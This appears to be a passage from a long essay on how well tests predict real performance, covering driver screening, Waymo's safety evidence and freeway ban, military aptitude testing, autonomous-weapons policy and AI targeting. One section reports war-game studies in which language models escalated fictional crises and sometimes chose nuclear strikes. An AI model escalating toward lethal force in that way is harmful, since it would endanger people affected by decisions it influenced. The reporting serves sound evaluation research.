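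The last column is also based on the assumption that the tests work as well for clinic patients as they did for the volunteers, which may be wrong. The Useful Field of View test did not identify the unsafe drivers among the volunteers with cognitive impairment. That group had only 13 unsafe drivers, so this is weak evidence against the test, but it concerns the kind of patient a doctor is most likely to be unsure about.

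If an authority cancelled the licence of everyone who failed the Multi-D, it would stop 39 unsafe drivers and 170 safe ones from driving. If it gave those 209 people a road test instead, the safe drivers would spend a morning on the test but keep their licences. The authority would need 209 road tests rather than 1,000, but it would miss the 11 unsafe drivers who pass the Multi-D. Anstey and colleagues recommend using the screening tests to decide who needs an assessment on the road.

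The road test is also a source task, though. A fifty-minute drive can't include every situation a driver meets, and people may drive more carefully beside an assessor. Anstey and colleagues did not compare the results with crash records, which they had earlier found to be inaccurate in Australia. Their study therefore shows which tests predict an assessor's verdict, but not how well those tests predict crashes.

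### 275 million miles without a death

RAND, an American research organisation, notes that a road test like the one for new drivers could show that an automated car has basic driving skills, but not how safe it is. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short drive partly because people who can park, merge and give way nearly always know what a row of traffic cones means. Software that can do those manoeuvres may not respond correctly to the cones, so this has to be checked separately.

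One alternative is to let automated cars drive in ordinary traffic and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how many miles this would take. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles ($3/(1.09\times 10^{-8})$) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

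A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have only a 55% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

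Injuries are common enough to make a test feasible. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to match that rate.

The 275 million figure is for a car that can drive anywhere a person can, so Kalra and Paddock used the death rate for the whole country. A car that keeps to certain streets needs to be compared with human drivers on those streets. The calculation also assumes that the car's death rate stays the same, but a developer would change the software many times in 12.5 years.

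RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until many automated cars are already on the road. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need other kinds of evidence, and that regulators need rules that can change with the technology.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo adopt an industry definition of a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Waymo's safety case covers its taxi service but did not cover its delivery business, which used the same driving system.

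*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a new version of its driving system or a new place to use it. Four are largely about whether the company has properly analysed hazards, checked that the car meets its written requirements, tracked known risks and monitored cars in service. Two more cover protection against hackers and the handling of software faults, which Waymo ranks by the worst harm they could plausibly cause.

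The other six concern driving:

- avoiding collisions that other road users start
- the predicted rate of collisions per million miles
- stopping or slowing where this gets in others' way
- obeying traffic law
- behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- situations that could cause severe injuries

For the first, Waymo simulates conflicts and compares the system with a model of a sober, attentive human driver. For the second, it combines real and simulated collisions and near misses to predict a rate, then compares it with the rate for human drivers.

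No single criterion outranks the rest. A committee of senior managers weighs the results together and makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The paper doesn't give the targets, so outsiders can learn what Waymo measures but not how well a system has to perform. Waymo's own staff also make every decision in this process.

### What Waymo checks again in a new place

A good record in Phoenix is evidence about Dallas to the extent that the same software faces similar situations there. Favarò and colleagues combine tests of the new version with records from earlier approved versions, provided those records are still relevant to how the new version behaves. Their confidence in the result depends partly on how much has changed.

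Other evidence has to be new. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo identifies a set of conflicts for a particular operating domain and simulates them with the new software before driverless service starts there. Two cities can also differ within one approved domain. For example, Waymo may have approved driving in rain up to a certain intensity, but it may rain more often in one city than in the other. The company can therefore limit miles in each city and introduce a new software version gradually, while checking whether the cars perform as it predicted.

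Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that each new area brings new uncertainty and risk. In four new cities in 2026, Waymo planned to give driverless rides to its own employees before the public. It opened its service on Dallas streets to everyone in August, but still had to test driverless cars on the city's freeways before taking passengers there. For freeways, Waymo must also review whether its staff are ready to handle incidents there. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company delays an expansion if the review does not establish readiness.

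This is close to Steel's advice to compare the stages where a difference is likely to matter. It has the same weakness, because somebody has to think of the difference in advance. Ariane 5's engineers had the new rocket's flight path but didn't test the old software with it.

### 271 million miles on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. Waymo says this is too few miles to compare death rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, but it is enough to compare injury rates. The table gives the rate of crashes in which anyone was injured, per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

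| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

In total, Waymo's cars had about 183 such crashes, and people driving the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,024. The human figure allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer crashes of this kind.

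Waymo's crash rate varied much less between cities than the human rate did, so someone predicting its rate in a sixth city would do better to start from 0.67 crashes per million miles than from "82% fewer crashes than human drivers". But Waymo chose these five cities and prepared for each of them, and none gets much snow, so its success there is weak evidence of how it would do in a city with hard winters.

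Waymo has also used simulation to try to get evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and put its system in their place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system doesn't make the mistakes those people made, but reconstructing human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only an automated car would make.

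Some critics accept the crash figures but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that crashing less than people on average isn't enough, because automated cars could do so and still drive negligently in particular situations or put particular groups at greater risk. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (2026) that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo says the comparison isn't meant to settle whether its cars are safe enough, which it decides beforehand through its own reviews.

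### California closes its freeways to Waymo

In May 2026, several of Waymo's cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction. Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways and in June filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In July it began resuming freeway rides, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

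On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The DMV called its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that the incidents had recurred despite the restrictions and corrective measures that followed earlier incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in other states too.

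Waymo says nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no collision occurred. It described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with officials to return to freeways. By early December, news outlets had not reported an end to the restriction.

The DMV's decision is consistent with Waymo's crash record, because the comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The 82% reduction probably wouldn't carry over to freeways. More than 60% of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided were collisions at intersections or with pedestrians and cyclists, which are rare on freeways. Without those types, the reduction on surface streets was about 67%. The freeway figure could be higher or lower, since speeds are much greater and the hazards are different.

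The record and the order also concern different events. Driving into a closure without hitting anyone doesn't count as an injury crash, however dangerous it is. Even if 20 such incidents had each injured someone, Waymo's total would have risen from 183 injury crashes to 203, and the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 80%. A regulator who looked only at the average could miss a fault that endangers road workers every time it occurs.

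Shared software makes such a fault more serious because every car that reaches the same closure may make the same mistake, whereas human drivers decide more or less separately. For the same reason, the three cars on Route 101 are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The problem also came back after Waymo tried to fix it. This is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the fix missed the cause or addressed only one of several.

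These incidents still don't show that Waymo's cars enter closures more often than people do. To show that, we would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly and how often human drivers fail to. The DMV didn't need that comparison to conclude that Waymo had not shown its cars were ready for freeways. The order also doesn't show that the cars are unfit for city streets, where they continue to carry passengers. Those streets have roadworks too, and any injury crashes there are already in the record.

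According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. More freeway miles would be poor evidence of this if few of them included a closure. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 separate encounters without a mistake. It could stage some encounters on a test track or in simulation, but would then have to show that the cars respond to a staged closure as they would to a real one. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over if a car starts to enter a closure.

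## Defence: from aptitude tests and trials to combat use

Armed forces can go years without a war, so they judge recruits and weapons largely by written tests, exercises and simulations. In the late 1970s, the US military accidentally admitted many people who should have failed its entrance test, and its records show how some of them performed.

### An error in the entrance test

In January 1976, all the US armed services began using one entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery. An applicant's total score on three of its parts, which covered vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial perception, decided whether they could enlist. Examiners used a table to convert this total into a percentile relative to the people serving in the Second World War, but the table was wrong. Applicants without a high school diploma typically had to reach the 31st percentile, which should have taken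 39 points out of 70 but took only 32 because of the error.

The recruits' trainers were the first to notice. According to CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*, the latest Marine recruits appeared from their scores to be the brightest ever, but Robert Barrow, the general in charge of their training, reported that they were "really slow". Bill Sims, an analyst at CNA, which does research for the Navy, found that the table raised low scores by 15 to 17 percentile points. Further studies confirmed the error. A corrected table came into use in October 1980, according to Angrist (1993), *The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination*.

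Estimates differ on how many people the military admitted by mistake. The National Research Council's *Modeling Cost and Performance for Military Enlistment* (1994) puts the number at about 250,000, and CNA puts it at about 360,000. Angrist cites an estimate that about a quarter of the men who enlisted between 1976 and 1980, and 41% of the black men, would not have qualified under the traditional standards.

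### How the wrongly admitted recruits did

The error removed much of the usual range restriction because the services trained and kept records on thousands of people who were below the pass mark.

Boyer's *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted* (1981) followed 12,781 men who joined the Navy in the summer of 1977. Under the corrected table, 1,581 of them should have been turned away. The figures below describe the men about 33 months after they joined.

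| | Qualified | Wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| High school graduates still serving | 79% | 75% |
| Non-graduates still serving | 55% | 51% |
| High school graduates who completed a job training school | 57% | 19% |
| Non-graduates who completed a job training school | 29% | 14% |

Across all education levels, about 71% of the qualified men and 57% of the wrongly admitted men were still serving, but most of that 14-point gap reflects differences in education rather than in test scores. Non-graduates left more often whatever their scores. Because the Navy required a higher score from them, they made up nearly three-quarters of the wrongly admitted men, compared with about a quarter of the qualified men. Among men with the same education, the gap was only 4 points.

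The gap in job training is much larger but harder to interpret. The percentages include men whom the Navy never sent to a training school, and the Navy chose whom to send partly by their test scores. A low percentage may therefore mean that the men failed the course or that they were never sent. The same problem affects Boyer's overall measure of success, which required a man to have completed a school, reached the fourth pay grade and stayed in the Navy. Only 89 of the 1,581 men had done all three.

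Oddly, among the wrongly admitted men, the lowest scorers did best. Of the 87 whose corrected scores were below the 10th percentile, 26 (30%) met all three conditions, compared with about 4% of the others. Boyer warns that the group is small, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference that large. Some of the scores may have been recorded wrongly, or these men may have done badly on the test for a reason that mattered less in their work, such as weak English.

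*Relationship of Mental and Educational Levels of Navy Male Enlisted Personnel* (Cory, Foley and Booth-Kewley, 1991), a larger study of about 71,000 men who enlisted in 1976, found a similar pattern to the main results. Compared with the lowest-scoring group that met the standard, the wrongly admitted men did worse mainly in promotion, and were also more likely to leave early. Their misconduct records were about the same, so the ability test was a poor guide to their behaviour. Among high school graduates who joined at the lowest rank, the wrongly admitted men had fewer demotions than every group except the top scorers, but men who were never promoted from that rank could not be demoted.

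These comparisons show that the test predicted something, but not how much of the difference was due to ability. Cory and colleagues point out that high scorers may have been promoted faster because the Navy gave them jobs with faster promotion, in which case the score helped to produce the outcome it was supposed to predict. Coaching by recruiters also made the groups less distinct, since some men counted as qualified may have learned the answers beforehand. Neither study measured job performance.

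The military had deliberately lowered its standards a decade earlier. *Reassessing Project 100,000* (Warne, 2026) reviews a programme that admitted 341,127 men between 1966 and 1971, nearly all with low test scores. About 95% passed basic training, compared with 97.5% of a control group, and 90% of those then passed training for their jobs, compared with 96%. But the services mostly gave them low-skill jobs, so these rates don't show how they would have done in other jobs. When the Navy put 30 of them through aircraft repair courses with extra help, six failed the last course, which had a usual failure rate of 1.2%. They scored far below other trainees on some tests of job knowledge, but their ratings on practical tasks such as metalworking were not significantly lower.

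The programme also tried to raise the men's abilities. Janice Laurence and Peter Ramsberger's *Low-Aptitude Men in the Military* (1991) reports that more than 80% of those in remedial reading courses reached the target of a fifth- or sixth-grade level. Warne found that the courses had few lasting effects on performance at work. The training improved the men's reading, but there was little sign of far transfer to their work.

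### Testing soldiers on the job

When the error became public, the Pentagon had little evidence to defend the test. The National Research Council notes that in the Army, scores were barely related to supervisors' ratings, speed of promotion or the chance of leaving early. Army schools were under such pressure to fill posts that they graduated nearly everyone, so passing a course was no longer much of a measure either. Clifford Alexander, the civilian head of the Army, argued that the scores were unrelated to job performance.

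The Pentagon responded by paying for direct tests of job performance. Over the following decade, examiners scored more than 15,000 troops as they carried out tasks from their own jobs. Across 25 jobs, soldiers who had scored at or above the 65th percentile on the entrance test did about half a standard deviation better than those between the 10th and 30th. If results follow a bell curve, a random soldier from the higher group would outscore a random one from the lower group about 64% of the time. Experience made up some of the difference. Soldiers from the lower group with three years' service did about as well as soldiers with one year's service whose entrance scores were just above the middle.

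A difference in averages between two groups doesn't show which recruits are good enough. On an earlier Army skills test for infantrymen, over 90% of the higher group passed, as did 70% of the lower group. An army that turned away the whole lower group would lose many soldiers who could do the job and would have to pay more to attract replacements. A RAND model that took both effects into account put the best share of recruits from the lower group at about 18%, compared with the Army's 50% in 1980.

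In *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), also at RAND, tested soldiers who operate Patriot missiles, a job in which mistakes can be disastrous. The soldiers took written tests and fought simulated air battles. Those with higher entrance scores destroyed more enemy aircraft, wasted fewer missiles and lost less of what they were defending. Moving up one score category, of the five or so the military uses, made at least as much difference as a year's experience. In *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators*, Winkler, Fernandez and Polich (1992) found that teams with higher scores were also better at setting up and repairing battlefield communications.

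The Patriot simulations are much closer to the role than a vocabulary test is, so they support the use of entrance scores better than the promotion records do. But the three results just mentioned don't cover the mistake that mattered most in Iraq in 2003, which was firing on friendly aircraft. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) observed that the batteries had faced nine missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With that many friendly flights, even a very rare misidentification was likely to happen at least once. Doing well in a simulation with many attackers is therefore weak evidence of how an operator will perform over weeks of watching mostly friendly aircraft.

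Patriot's readiness was still in question after years of use. In 2016, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still considered Patriot training inadequate to prepare operators for complex engagements. A newer version of the system, tested mostly against simulated targets, sometimes selected the wrong type of missile and had problems with the equipment that distinguishes friends from enemies.

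### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It issued its policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text does not ban them, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and that senior officials review and approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

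The directive also requires developers to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use practical countermeasures. If they change the system after its initial operational tests, they must test it again to make sure that the change has not weakened its safety features, and they must test any new mode of operation separately. A rule like this would have applied to Ariane 5's reused software only if somebody had counted the new flight path as a change.

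The requirement about opponents has no equivalent in medicine or driving, since soldiers try to evade detection but patients don't try to fool a scanner. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a trial in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by having marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the system without being noticed, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and another dressed as a tree.

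The six days of data could have given the system an excellent detection rate for people walking. The $3/n$ rule would not have protected against failure in combat, because an enemy chooses the cases and will keep choosing whichever one works. Trials for such a role need people whose job is to beat the system, and the results hold only until someone thinks of a new trick.

The directive sets no maximum error rate, so the officials who review a weapon have to decide how reliable it must be. The directive is department policy, not law, so the department can revise it. A senior official can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

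### From simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials. A program by Heron Systems, a small company, beat seven others and then won all five of its simulator fights against an experienced F-16 pilot.

Five wins out of five is limited evidence. Even if the fights had been independent, the result would show with 95% confidence only that this pilot had at most a 45% chance of winning each one. The conditions also favoured the program. It was given its opponent's exact position, and both sides had only guns. It often attacked head-on at very short range, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. The program had nothing to lose in a collision, and the contest did not penalise it for taking that risk.

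After the contest, DARPA moved to real flight in stages rather than treating the result as proof that AI could fly a fighter. It used the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can control it. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) reports that AI programs flew the aircraft in December 2022 against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The team met no major problems, but the aircraft behaved differently in some ways from the simulation. Engineers could then correct the software before adding another aircraft.

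In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to flying nose to nose, coming within about 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but DARPA says they did not need to during the dogfights. According to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

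A great deal therefore had to be tested again, even though the task had the same name. The simulator win was evidence that a program could learn good tactics, but only the flights could show that it could carry them out in a real aircraft and keep a safe distance. DARPA did not announce who won, which is consistent with the flights' main purpose of finding out whether the software could fly safely. The flights did not test other parts of combat, including live weapons, jamming and deciding whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile.

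### The dispute over Claude in weapons

Programs that fly dogfights are built for that task, but in early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over whether a general-purpose model, Claude, could be used in weapons. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's case in a public statement that February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but said that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for them and can't be trusted to use the judgment that trained troops do. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable.

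The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the Pentagon did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and objected to a company dictating how it makes operational decisions. The government later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of its products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, and that a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

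Neither side's public case included a test of Claude in the role. Amodei's statement gave no error rates for choosing targets and described no trials. He is an expert who knows the product well, and his company would gain from selling more of it, so his judgment deserves some weight. But the evidence behind it presumably comes from other work, such as coding, conversation and office tasks. How relevant that evidence is to a weapon would depend on what Claude did in it, because a model that summarises reports for an analyst can fail in different ways from one that decides when to fire.

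The Pentagon's argument was about authority, and it could be right about that even if Claude is unreliable, because a lawful use can still fail. Under Directive 3000.09, the military would have to test an autonomous weapon built around Claude before using it, and those tests would be far better evidence of reliability than either party's statement. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's power to influence its models was itself a security risk, but that concerns the supplier and does not settle whether Claude is reliable.

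However, the heavier burden of proof falls on whoever proposes to put a system in a role where mistakes kill people. They need evidence that it is ready, and a supplier can justify refusing that use just by pointing out that no such evidence exists. Amodei claimed slightly more than that, but the weaker claim is enough to support the company's refusal for now.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have also tested language models as military decision-makers in invented crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model run eight fictional countries. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from a diplomatic visit to a full nuclear attack. All five models tested this way escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they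 used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in how to behave.

Newer models were no more peaceful in a harsher game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them.

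The games measure a disposition that the setting may have partly created, so they don't show that a model with any influence over a real crisis would start a nuclear war. A crisis described in a few paragraphs, with nuclear attack on the list of options, resembles the opening of a thriller, and a model may continue it like one. The games also lack real deaths, objections from generals and calls from allies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection to questionnaires applies here too.

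The lack of a human comparison is a further problem, because people also take risks in games that they wouldn't take in office. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts', but differed significantly on particular actions. The models' choices also varied with the model and with whether it chose directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players. The simulated discussions were implausibly harmonious. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what it chose.

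This last result is more useful to a commander than the count of nuclear strikes. A staff officer who used a model to predict how a reckless opponent would behave might get much the same answer as for a cautious one, and wouldn't know it from a single answer. Military staffs do make such predictions, and they could check a model for this weakness with their own scenarios. None of the games tested whether a model can tell a military vehicle from a tractor, so they provide almost no evidence about Claude in an autonomous weapon.

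### The school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

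Maven reportedly used Claude at the time, but nobody has established that Claude, or any other model, contributed to the strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

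The possible causes have different implications. If an old record listed the building as a military site, a model or a careful clerk could have read the record perfectly and still passed on the mistake. If a model misread an image, the same fault might affect other targets. If the people approving strikes had too little time to check them, a better model might not have helped much. As with a chatbot's odd answer, the error alone isn't enough to determine which of these happened.

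It doesn't reveal the system's error rate either. Suppose that every target on a list of 1,000 had a 99.9% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrong target would still be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

A terrible mistake can therefore happen when the error rate is low, or when it is much higher and other mistakes have not come to light. Even a low rate would not make the system acceptable, because no strike on a school is tolerable and a military that picks targets faster also has to check them faster. To judge whether the targeting process was ready for use at that speed, investigators would need to know what information the system displayed about the school, what the people who approved the strike did with that information, and how many other targets were based on records just as old.
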